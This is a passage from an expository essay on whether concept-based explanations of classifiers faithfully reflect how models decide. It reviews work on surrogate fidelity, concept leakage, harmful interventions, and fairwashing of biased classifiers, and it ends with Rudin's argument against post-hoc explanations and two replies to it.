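*ŷ*ᵢ = Σ *α*ᵢₖ *s*ₖ.

It has no parameters to learn. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate stands for the mental arithmetic a person must do to get from the explanation to the output. If reaching the output requires another complicated network, the person still doesn't understand how the model produced it.

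SURF compares the surrogate with the classifier across all classes, using the average absolute difference between their raw class scores and the total variation distance between their probabilities. It uses both measures because raw scores are on a different scale in each model, while probabilities give little weight to classes other than the most likely one.

The test used a classifier of everyday objects and three explanations whose order of faithfulness was known in advance. The perfect explanation copies the directions and importances from the classifier's own last layer. The second keeps the directions but randomizes the importances, and the third randomizes both. The test compared SURF with two earlier measures. The measure from ICE, a concept-discovery method, rebuilds the internal representation from the concepts and runs the classifier's last layer on it. The measure from ConceptSHAP,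 Yeh and colleagues' method, rebuilds the representation with a trained network of about a million parameters. The first three columns give top-1 agreement, the percentage of images for which the surrogate and the classifier predict the same label.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP measure | ICE measure | SURF surrogate | SURF rank correlation | SURF probability distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.02 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
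| Random importances | 9.02 | 100 | 97.5 | 0.13 | 0.862 |
| Fully random | 97.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.00 | 0.883 |

The ConceptSHAP measure gave the fully random explanation 97.6 per cent agreement and the perfect one 9.02 per cent. A large trained network can learn to recover labels from meaningless directions, so its success need not reflect the quality of the explanation. The result also depended on the training loss, since a network trained with a different loss scored about 6 per cent in all three cases. The ICE measure could not detect the random importances because its surrogate never uses them.

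The middle row matters most for two-headed models. With random importances, SURF's own surrogate still gave the same label as the classifier on 97.5 per cent of images. Rank correlation, which compares how the two order all the classes, fell from 1.00 to 0.13, and the probability distance rose to 0.862 out of 1. When two sets of probabilities favour the same label, they must overlap by at least the smaller of the two probabilities for that label. The overlap here averaged only 0.138, so on a typical image either the surrogate or the classifier gave the shared label a low probability. A surrogate can therefore agree with the classifier on most labels even when its explanation has the wrong importance for every concept.

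Kumar and Ahuja found the same pattern when they applied SURF to seven existing methods, each with five concepts per class. On the object photographs, five of the seven matched the classifier's label more than 90 per cent of the time, but their probability distances ranged from 0.195 to 0.878. CRAFT had the largest distance, almost as bad as the fully random explanation, despite 90.6 per cent agreement. The method with the highest agreement, 99.7 per cent, had a distance of 0.384, about twice that of a sparse autoencoder with 99.2 per cent agreement. When the task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, they could test only two methods, and the better one differed from the model by 3.67 years on average.

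They attribute the poor scores partly to methods that discover each class's concepts only from images of that class, because those concepts then have to account for scores on very different images. Three of the methods also need a residual, which users cannot see, to reproduce the output fully. Adding concepts steadily improved only two methods, and their gains soon levelled off.

SURF is a much better test of matching than the agreement rate, but it still tests only matching, because it compares outputs on unchanged images and does not check what happens when a concept changes. If the wording classifier and the concept classifier gave matching raw scores for every class on every review in a test set, they would get a perfect result on both of SURF's metrics. The perfect explanation also scores perfectly by construction, since the surrogate has the same form as the layer it explains. SURF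 applies only to a model's last linear layer, so it would need adapting for CLMN, whose direct head has a nonlinear step. The check with random explanations is easier to transfer. If an evaluation gives shuffled derivations the same score as real ones, it should not count as evidence of faithfulness.

### Derivations that can affect the answer

A derivation in CLMN cannot influence the official label. If someone wrote a mistake into the rule, the direct head would still give the same label. When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the written steps become part of the input for what follows, so they can affect the answer, and one can test whether they do.

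Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) test this in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* with a method they call Concept Walk. They gave Qwen 3-4B, a small reasoning model, requests for music playlists, some of which were hateful or harmful. To get a "safety direction", they averaged the model's internal states over unsafe requests and subtracted the average over similar safe ones. They then measured how closely the internal state at each step of the written reasoning aligned with that direction.

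Next, they inserted a flawed step near the middle of the reasoning and let the model continue. They called a case "hard" if the mistake affected the outcome and "easy" if it did not. In hard cases, the safety signal shifted, often for several steps. For example, a flawed step in the reasoning about a request for classic rock changed both the signal and the final decision. In easy cases, such as a playlist for a bar crawl, the signal shifted briefly and then returned to its earlier course. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contributed to the answer in hard cases but contributed little in easy ones.

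The conclusion about hard cases is more convincing, although part of the result follows from how the cases were sorted. If a mistake changes the answer, one would expect it to leave some trace in the model's internal state. The conclusion about easy cases has a competing explanation, because a model that encounters a bad step, rejects it and returns to a sound argument may be using its reasoning well. To show that the reasoning didn't affect the answer, one would also need to remove or replace the correct steps and find that the answer stayed the same.

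The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one model and synthetic requests, and few of the unsafe cases survived the filtering. Li and colleagues learned the safety direction while the model answered without written reasoning, and they caution that the direction may partly reflect patterns of refusal. Still, unlike a comparison of two labels, the experiment changes the explanation and measures the effect on the process that gives the answer.

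### Making the contributions part of the computation

Another option is to design the model so that the official label has to come from the concepts in the explanation. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It inserts a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an internal representation using a few concepts from a long list. The lists have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 32 are active in each patch of the image. The autoencoder rebuilds the representation from the active concepts, and the rest of the classifier receives only the rebuilt version, so information that the concepts do not carry cannot reach the label. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell by less than 3 per cent.

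The later layers use an operation called a B-cos transform, which makes it possible to divide the score for a class exactly among the concepts:

score for class *c* = Σ contribution of concept *k* to class *c*.

In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score. In another case, the model mistook basketball for volleyball, and concepts for a ball, jerseys and players' limbs raised the scores for both sports. These contributions are part of the calculation that produced the label, so the user can diagnose the actual mistake.

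However, an exact division of the score does not show how the score would change if a concept disappeared. A B-cos unit multiplies a weighted sum by a power of the cosine between its weights and its inputs, so the effective weights change with the input. Take one unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, inputs of 1 and 1, and a power of 1. The weighted sum is 1.4, the cosine is about 0.99, and the output is 1.386, which divides into contributions of 0.594 and 0.792. If the second input becomes 0, the weighted sum and the cosine are both 0.6, so the output is 0.36. The output falls by 1.026, which is more than the 0.792 that the second input contributed.

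Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order, starting with the largest contribution. Scores and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures of importance. This supports using the contributions to judge which concepts matter, although Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion apply here too. At one layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. When the researchers left that set in place, the contributions still ranked concepts better than the alternatives did. However, a user learns little about a particular photograph from a concept that contributes to every decision.

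FaCT guarantees the connection between concepts and label, which CLMN does not, but its concepts start without names. People chose CLMN's concepts, such as "food" and "noise", before training. FaCT's users have to name the concepts afterwards by looking at example images or applying a labelling tool, and the tool labelled the concept for players' limbs "flexible".

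## Whether the concepts in a derivation mean what their names say

A concept that people name before training can still end up representing something else. The ablation in Yang is a clear example. The table shows BERT's results with the direct loss always on and the other two losses on or off. Accuracies are in per cent and the gap is in percentage points.

| Other losses switched on | Direct head | Concept head | Accuracy gap | Concept values |
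|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.63 | 8.35 | 60.28 | 71.76 |
| Concept loss | 69.57 | 19.59 | 49.98 | 87.26 |
| Rule loss | 67.51 | 67.32 | 0.19 | 26.46 |
| Both | 69.26 | 65.35 | 3.91 | 85.85 |

The run with only the rule loss, mentioned earlier for its narrow gap, has the most accurate concept head, but it gets fewer concept values right than random guessing among positive, negative and unknown would. A developer who looked only at the labels would still choose it. Adding concept supervision made most of the values correct, but the concept head lost about two points and the gap widened to 3.91.

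The rule loss rewards the concept head for a correct label, whatever the embeddings contain. Without the concept loss, the embedding called "noise" doesn't have to represent noise, so training can fill it with anything that helps predict the rating, such as the general tone of the review. The concept head then works as a second direct head with named hidden values. Its derivations would lead to the official label more often, but they would falsely present the prediction as based on concepts such as noise and price.

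A gap can therefore close because the concept head uses the concepts better or because the concepts lose their meaning. Supervision counteracts this loss of meaning but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Adding the rule loss to the concept loss lowered concept accuracy from 87.26 to 85.85 per cent, but each setup was run only once, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

Concept accuracy can also be fairly high when a model has not been trained to predict its concepts. With both losses off, 71.76 per cent of the concept values were still right. A layer that nearly always outputs the most common value could achieve this. The macro F1 score, which gives rare and common values equal weight, fits this explanation, since it was 44.61 in this run and 85.63 with the concept loss on.

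### How a concept score can carry the label

A model can predict its concepts correctly and still encode other information in them. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts don't help distinguish them. But the model passes on scores between 0 and 1, and joint training can shift those scores slightly depending on the animal.

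| Animal | Fur score | Tail score | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

A label predictor that answers "cat" when the difference is positive is always right. The user sees two correctly detected concepts and a correct label, but "it has fur and a tail" cannot be the reason for answering "cat", since dogs have both too. If someone correctly confirms that a dog has fur by setting its fur score to 1, the difference becomes +0.08 and the label wrongly changes to "cat".

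Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ the value or embedding inside the model, and *Y* the label. Concepts-task leakage occurs when the internal value carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*).

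If cats and dogs are equally common, the true value of "fur" gives 0 bits of information about which animal it is, while the score gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the animal.

Interconcept leakage occurs when the internal value of one concept carries too much information about another concept, *C*ⱼ:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ).

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. The two correlate, so the true grade gives some information about the stage. If a model's grade score contains more information about the stage than the true grade does, a doctor who reads the grade and stage scores as independent findings may count the same evidence twice.

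Leakage can be extreme even when the concepts are enough to determine the label. Havasi and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck with λ at 0.01 on the bird photographs, using majority-vote concepts, which determine the species. The model identified 82.1 per cent of the birds but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1 per cent. With λ at 0.1, label accuracy was about the same, but the model got all 112 concepts right for 47.9 per cent.

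Havasi and colleagues blame the way these models predict each concept separately, which can produce impossible combinations such as fur together with scales. They built a bottleneck that predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, and passes only yes-or-no values to the label predictor. It predicted every concept correctly for 81.4 per cent of the birds and the species correctly for 81.7 per cent. In this case, at least, a model could avoid leakage with almost no loss of accuracy.

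CLMN is more vulnerable to leakage than a model with yes-or-no values, because an embedding can carry much more information than a shift in a number's second decimal place. Parisini and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models leak substantially whatever their settings. Training requires each embedding to predict one yes-or-no concept but does not limit what else it contains.

### What the usual measures miss

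Concept accuracy cannot detect this kind of leakage because it depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls. In a small experiment, Parisini and colleagues used two yes-or-no concepts and a label that was "yes" if at least one concept was present. A joint bottleneck with λ at 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy as a bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no values, yet its scores for the first concept formed separate clusters depending on the label and the other concept. With λ at 0.01, the distribution of those scores looked more like the label's than the concept's.

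Replacing a model's predicted concept values with the true ones reveals more about leakage. Parisini and colleagues train a new label predictor on the true values, then subtract the original model's accuracy on those values from the new predictor's accuracy. A positive difference means the original predictor depended on something that the true values don't contain. A difference of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a predictor may be accurate with true values and still use leaked information when it receives predicted ones.

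They also go too far in treating a fall in accuracy after corrections as certain evidence of leakage. Verghese and colleagues note that correcting one concept but not related ones can create a combination that never occurred in training. The predictor may then fail even if no concept carried extra information.

Other measures try to estimate the leaked information directly. The Oracle Impurity Score uses small networks trained to predict each concept from the internal value of another. Parisini and colleagues report that this score is relatively high even for bottlenecks with yes-or-no values, where leakage cannot occur, and that it varies widely when repeated on the same model. They propose separate scores for the two kinds of leakage and report that these predict a model's response to interventions better than earlier measures. Yang evaluates CLMN's concepts by accuracy and F1, and no published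 evaluation of CLMN includes leakage scores for its embeddings.

### Detectors that respond to the wrong part of the input

A concept value can also mislead when the detector bases it on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a detector depends on the part of an image that shows its concept. For example, a detector for tail colour should respond to changes in the tail and not to changes elsewhere.

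Raman and colleagues blacked out parts of the bird photographs and measured how much the concept scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the relevant part changed a score by 0.113 on average, and covering a part belonging to another concept changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour when the tail was no longer visible. They explain that such models infer the colour from the body or head. A concept embedding model did no better, with changes of 0.035 and 0.034. The difference was larger on photographs of everyday objects, at 0.144 against 0.095.

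The small size of these shifts is not very informative, because most of the concepts are absent from any one bird and a score near zero has little room to fall. The problem is that the two shifts are nearly equal. This may be partly due to the majority-vote labels, since a detector trained on them can do well by identifying the species and inferring the tail from it.

To rule out such shortcuts, Raman and colleagues generated images in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. They then searched for changes outside a shape's own position that would alter the model's score for that shape. With seven-layer detectors, these changes moved the scores by 1.0 on average, the largest possible amount, even though the models had perfect accuracy on ordinary images. Such adversarial images would not occur by chance, and covering another shape moved the same detectors'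 scores by only 0.052. The experiment mainly shows that a detector with perfect accuracy can still respond to changes outside its shape's position, and it is weaker evidence of how detectors behave in normal use.

This fault can occur without leakage. A tail-colour value of exactly "yes" or "no" has no decimals to carry extra information, but it may still describe the head. Similarly, a service detector for restaurant reviews might respond to complaints about food, because diners often complain about both. One could test for this by rewriting only the sentence about food and checking whether the service value changes. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made detectors more consistent, so training on reviews with good food and bad service should help to separate the two.

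### A separate route for the missing information

When the concepts leave out information needed to predict the label, that information has to reach the label predictor through the concept values or through a side channel. Havasi and colleagues argue for a side channel. Their label predictor receives yes-or-no concepts along with unnamed yes-or-no features, up to 100 for the bird data. It is trained on the true concept values, so distorting the predicted ones would not reduce the label error.

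They trained these models on only some of the available concepts. With the side channel, accuracy matched that of a joint bottleneck with leaky scores. When they averaged the side channel out, accuracy fell to that of a yes-or-no bottleneck with no side channel. They conclude that the side channel held the information that would otherwise have leaked into the concepts.

Koh and colleagues worried that such a model would put the label in the side channel and stop responding to its concepts. Havasi and colleagues found that it didn't. On the hospital records, corrections helped as much as they did in a model trained with every concept. On the birds, they helped less when the model had only one or two groups of concepts, but the difference soon disappeared as the researchers added groups.

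This addresses the worry about corrections but not the one about explanations. Debot and Marra found that removing the side channel changed many labels in published designs, even where the concepts would have been enough. A model can respond well when someone corrects all its concepts, yet still take many of its labels from the side channel when no one does. Havasi and colleagues' design gives users good reason to trust a statement such as "the model detected a complaint about noise", but they still don't know how much that complaint affected the label.

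CLMN also has a side channel, but it leads to the direct head. That head can get all the information it needs from the encoded text, so training it is unlikely to distort the concepts. The concept head has no side channel, yet the rule loss penalises it for every wrong label, including labels that the concepts cannot determine. This encourages leakage in the embeddings that produce the derivation. If Havasi and colleagues are right, it would be safer to stop training the concept head to predict labels that its concepts cannot support.

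### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always a fault. If concept sets are usually incomplete, an accurate model has to use other information, so leakage should be judged by whether that information interferes with the concepts. On this account, leakage is benign when the model's internal values satisfy two conditions.

The definition splits each concept's internal value into an aligned part, *C̄*ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual, *R*ᵢ, which it leaves alone. *R* stands for all the residuals together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

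*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

The residuals must contain all the information in the input that helps predict the label once the concepts are known. For the restaurant whose harbour view made up for its noise, they must include information about the view.

The other condition, localisation, is

*I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*. What the aligned part of "noise" adds to the rest of the model's internal values should match what the true noise level adds to the other true concepts. If the residuals already contained the noise level, the aligned part would add nothing, and changing it might have no effect.

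Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both conditions with one extra training loss, *L*(int), which is the average label error after every concept has received its true value. Under ideal conditions, the lowest value that this loss can reach is

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

Training cannot change *H*(*Y* | *C*), so the only way to lower the loss is to put more of the information about *Y* that the concepts lack into the residuals. In the earlier example, 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the label remained once the concepts were known, and the text could remove 0.2 bits of it. The loss is therefore 0.4 bits if the residuals hold nothing useful and 0.2 bits if they satisfy sufficiency.

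No part of this loss enforces localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation happens because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true noise level in one place, using it from there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To support this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on the birds with no loss for predicting concepts, but set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values when computing *L*(int). The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons' own values came to track the concepts, with an average score of 80.79 on a measure where chance is 50.

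The main comparison uses the two bird models with 22 concepts described earlier: the independent bottleneck and the much more accurate model with 500 unnamed numbers. The larger model was trained with *L*(int) and improved when people corrected its concepts, but the same design trained without that loss did not.

Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. Both end in a weighted sum, so one can take the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and count how many the models share. They shared 4.31 on average, which is high given that the larger model had 522 inputs. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a version of the larger model without *L*(int) shared only 2.01 with the independent bottleneck.

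It shows that the two models rank their most important concepts similarly, but not that the concepts decide the label. Suppose the five largest weights for a species are 3 each, and each of the 500 unnamed numbers has a weight of 0.2. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the five concepts can add up to 15 points to the score, while the unnamed numbers can add up to 100 without any of them appearing in the list. The models' accuracies also differ by 25.7 points, so they gave different labels to at least a quarter of the photographs despite their similar lists.

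### Whether a partial explanation is honest

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a model with leakage only partly explains its labels, but replies that a model without leakage explains them no better when concepts are missing. Experts also give partial reasons for their decisions. If both explanations are partial, one might as well use the model whose labels are more accurate.

This reply confuses the label a model gives with the label it should have given. A strict bottleneck with the four restaurant concepts labels the harbour restaurant negative, and its derivation fully explains that mistake from the concepts onward. The derivation can't explain the correct label, but the model never gives that label. A leaky model that labels the restaurant positive is more useful, but the concepts it displays leave out the view, which is the reason for the positive label.

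A partial explanation can still be honest if the system marks it as partial. "Positive; noise and price count against this, and the deciding information is not among the listed concepts" would be a good explanation. Producing it requires measuring how much the residuals contributed to this particular label, which concept accuracy, average gains from corrections and overlapping weights don't show.

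Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics say what they would measure. This is a fair criticism of much of the debate, but Debot and Marra's independence score is one such measure. A model could have benign leakage and a low independence score.

### Corrections that make the label worse

Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, reply that the two conditions don't even guarantee that corrections help. They prove this by constructing a model that meets localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, but in which correcting a concept does great damage.

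Put in terms of restaurants, let *C* be 1 for a quiet room and 0 for a loud one, and let *U* be 1 if there is a view and 0 if not. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The view is not among the model's concepts. The rating is

*Y* = *C* + *bU*,

where *b* is greater than 1, so the view matters more than the noise. The detector's value for "quiet", *Ĉ*, is wrong with probability *p*. The residual doesn't store the view directly. It is 1 if the view and the detector's value differ, and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor recovers the view by comparing the residual with the concept value.

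Suppose *b* is 10 and the restaurant is quiet and has a view, so its rating should be 11. The detector wrongly outputs "loud".

| | Value for "quiet" | Residual | View, as recovered | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mistake about noise caused an error of 1 point. Correcting the mistake makes the comparison with the residual give the wrong result, so the predictor loses its information about the view and the error grows to 10 points.

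The average squared error rises from *p* to *b*²*p*, or from 0.05 to 5 if the detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The model satisfies localisation because, given the residual, the value for "quiet" provides 1 bit of information about the rating, as much as the true noise level does. It falls short of sufficiency by 0.29 bits when *p* is 5 per cent and by 0.08 bits when *p* is 1 per cent. Lowering *p* can make this shortfall arbitrarily small, and the increase in error can then be made arbitrarily large by raising *b*.

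Raising *b* can make the added error arbitrarily large, but it also increases the variance of the ratings, which is (1 + *b*²)/4. The added error is always less than 4*p* times that variance, so it stays below 4 per cent of the variance if the detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time. However, a person's correction changes the prediction only when the detector is wrong, and in this model every such correction makes the prediction worse.

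The theorem is also a weaker refutation than it may appear. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that benign leakage is necessary but not sufficient, because the response to a correction also depends on the label predictor. *L*(int) would also discourage this particular model, because storing the view directly in the residual would reduce the error after correction to zero. Experiments would have to show whether training avoids such arrangements in practice.

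Verghese and colleagues tested this first on artificial data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. They tried all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five. Without any special training, 84 per cent of the orders at some point raised the average error above its level with no corrections. With *L*(int) added, the error was no longer higher after all five corrections, but it could still be higher after only some of them. This matters because few users would check every concept.

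They therefore added a loss term. In training, they correct a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalise the model if the label error rises. The penalty can change only the residuals and the label predictor, not the predicted concept values, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by changing what it detects.

On the bird data, they sampled 512 correction orders for the 80 concept sets described earlier. The table gives averages over those sets. Harm is the rise in average prediction error, so a negative figure means corrections helped.

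| Training | Harm with all concepts corrected | Greatest harm along the way | Orders with a harmful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| With *L*(int) | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With *L*(int) and the step penalty | not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Models with neither loss had an average harm of 0.0198 after all the corrections. These effects are small. A rise of 0.0054 would, for example, lower the probability of the correct species from 0.700 to 0.696. The percentages of harmful orders look high because Verghese and colleagues count any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful. But each figure is an average over the test photographs, so some individual corrections may do much more harm.

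Species accuracy was almost the same under all three kinds of training, but the concept values were slightly less accurate with the extra losses. Their mean squared error was 0.141 without those losses, 0.156 with *L*(int) and 0.146 with both. So a loss that makes corrections more useful can make the uncorrected concept values, which most users would read, a little less accurate.

Fewer harmful corrections would make a model safer to use but wouldn't make its explanations honest. A restaurant classifier could improve its prediction every time someone corrected "noise" and still take most of its labels from the residuals. If the restaurant's view decided the label but the classifier listed only food, noise and price beneath it, the derivation would give the wrong reason even if each concept meant exactly what its name says.

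## How explanations fitted after the fact can mislead

If the view decided the label but the derivation cites noise and price, the derivation misleads by accident. A company can also mislead on purpose without inventing anything. It can fit many readable models that each match most of its classifier's outputs, then publish only the one that makes the classifier look best. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that does this to hide discrimination.

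### Searching for an explanation that looks fair

Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a company whose classifier treats two groups unequally and that expects an audit. "Fairwashing" is their term for giving the false impression that such a classifier is fair. Their program, LaundryML, searches through rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules that end in a default answer. It gives each list the score

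(1 − β) × mismatch + β × unfairness + λ × *K*,

where lower is better. Mismatch is the share of people for whom the list and the classifier give different answers, so one minus the mismatch is the agreement rate, which they call fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable answers, and *K* is the number of rules.

Suppose one list differs from the classifier for 5 per cent of people and has an unfairness of 0.12, while another of the same length differs for 9 per cent and has an unfairness of 0.06. With β at 0.2, the first scores 0.064 and the second 0.084 (leaving out the equal length terms), so the more accurate list has the lower, and therefore better, score. With β at 0.5, the scores are 0.085 and 0.075, and the fairer-looking list has the better score. The program produces 50 lists for each setting, and the company can choose any of them.

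They tested this on two random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. One used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether a Florida defendant would reoffend within two years. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as the classifier.

| Dataset | Groups | Classifier's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
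|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks inputs by importance placed sex second for the income classifier and last for the rule list. Between the other classifier and its rule list, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

The recidivism list is a poor explanation because it gives the wrong answer for a quarter of the people. The income result is more worrying, since arithmetic suggests that even much higher fidelity would not have prevented it. The rule list lowered the gap between the sexes by 7.2 percentage points. Women make up about a third of the dataset, so a surrogate could produce the same drop by changing the answer for 7.2 per cent of the women, or 2.4 per cent of everyone. Its fidelity could then be as high as 97.6 per cent.

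Aïvodji and colleagues also explained individual predictions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income classifier had rated as low earners, they looked for a rule list that gave her the same rating and was fair among people similar to her. With β at 0.9, they found a list with zero unfairness for every woman. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a list can meet both requirements by rating everyone similar to her as a low earner.

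In a later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted each explanation as closely as possible to the classifier's labels while keeping the explanation's unfairness below a fixed limit. They used four datasets, four kinds of classifier, three kinds of explanation and four definitions of fairness. The table shows how unequally the classifiers gave favourable answers, and the fidelity of logistic regression explanations that appeared less than half as unfair as the classifier, whichever definition of fairness was used.

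| Dataset | Classifiers' gap between groups | Fidelity of the fairer-looking explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.16 to 0.17 | above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | 0.09 to 0.10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.24 to 0.28 | above 81% |
| Default Credit | 0.02 to 0.03 | above 90% |

Fidelity was lowest on COMPAS, where there was the most unfairness to hide, while the credit classifiers had hardly any. Fairwashing therefore reduces fidelity, but on Adult Income an explanation could halve a substantial fairness gap and still match more than nine in ten labels.

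Testing a doctored explanation on people the company had not prepared for may not expose it. When Aïvodji and colleagues ran this test, they found about the same combinations of fidelity and unfairness as before. The explanations also fitted other classifiers trained for the same task. In their example, an explanation that matched a neural network on 95 per cent of people matched three other classifiers on 93 to 95 per cent. However, this example required little concealment, because the classifiers' own difference in false positive rates was 0.06 and the explanation's only had to be below 0.05.

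They conclude that fidelity cannot expose fairwashing and suggest calculating how fair an explanation could look at a given level of fidelity. If it could look very fair, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the classifier is fair. That calculation requires the classifier's labels, though, and an auditor who has those can compare the two groups' outcomes without an explanation.

### The same result without intent

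If the developer is honest, CLMN's concept head has no built-in tendency to make the direct head look fairer than it is. Its training has no fairness term, and nobody searches through 50 versions of it for a flattering one. But if only the direct head has picked up a bias, the concept head will look fairer, because it learns from the correct labels and nothing in its training pushes it to reproduce that bias. If the bias is in the labels, both heads may learn it.

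Two other features of fairwashing do carry over. The explanation comes from a model that doesn't produce the decision, and many different explanations can fit the labels about equally well. Training has to select one of them, and in CLMN it selects for accuracy on the labels.

A developer can also make the selection unintentionally. Suppose a lender's concepts are income, debt and payment history, and its direct head has learned to use postcodes that correlate with race. No derivation can include postcodes because they are not on the list of concepts, so every refusal will appear to rest on the applicant's finances. LaundryML has to search for a rule list that makes little use of race, but here the choice of concepts has already excluded race. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking derivations is also carrying out a mild form of LaundryML's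 search.

### Rudin's argument and two replies

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the core of her argument before answering it. The version below includes that core and the other steps her recommendation needs.

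1. An explanation fitted to an opaque model either matches everything the model computes or departs from it somewhere.
2. If it matches everything, it could replace the model, and nobody would need the model.
3. If it departs somewhere, it is wrong about the model there.
4. Nobody should have to rely on an explanation that may be wrong about a high-stakes decision.
5. A readable model would be accurate enough to make the decision itself.

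The second premise is hard to deny. If CLMN's concept head gave the same label as the direct head for every possible review, Yang could delete the direct head and lose nothing. The concept head would then supply the model's label, and its rule would be part of how the model reached it. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the task. With BERT, switching to the concept head would lower CLMN's accuracy by 3.91 points, which might be acceptable for restaurant reviews but perhaps not for a diagnosis.

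The defenders mostly dispute the fourth premise. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match the mental process behind their judgements, and that people rely on them anyway. They also cite evidence of practical benefits. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who used an AI system to find lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when it highlighted the relevant parts of the x-ray. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. The second result is more relevant here, because better decisions alone don't show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows.

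*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares explanations fitted after the fact with scientific idealisations. A physicist who ignores air resistance uses a false description of a falling object, but knows that the error is small for a stone and large for a feather. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the user acknowledges, and requires users to know where the explanation departs from the model.

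Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to recognise type 2 diabetes from pancreatic tissue and used explanation methods to find which parts of the tissue it relied on. The explanations suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the difference statistically. Even if the explanations had been wrong about the model, the measurements could still have confirmed or refuted the hypothesis.

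A loan applicant who receives a derivation has nothing like the tissue to measure. The derivation is a claim about why the model refused the loan, so it is useful only if it describes the model correctly. Oh limits the defence to scientific uses and concedes that "bounded factivity" does not yet have measurable criteria.

Oh also argues that accepting a readable model is much like accepting an approximate explanation of an opaque one, because a readable model only approximates the world. But when a readable model is wrong about the world, it gives wrong labels, which people can discover by comparing them with what happens. An error in an explanation leaves the opaque model's labels unchanged, so the same comparison can't reveal it.

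### A derivation that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose a lender tests its concept head and finds that, for 95 per cent of 10,000 applications, the derivation correctly describes how the direct head reached its decision. This is a much stronger result than 95 per cent agreement between labels. The derivations for the other 500 applications are wrong, and whether Rudin or her critics are right about this system depends on which applications those are.

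If the errors occur at random, a manager who reads 200 derivations to learn the most common reasons for refusal will read about ten false ones, which are unlikely to change the ranking. The derivations are therefore a useful approximation for the manager. But Rudin's objection applies to an applicant who reads a single derivation, because the applicant has a one in 20 chance of getting a false reason and no way to tell.

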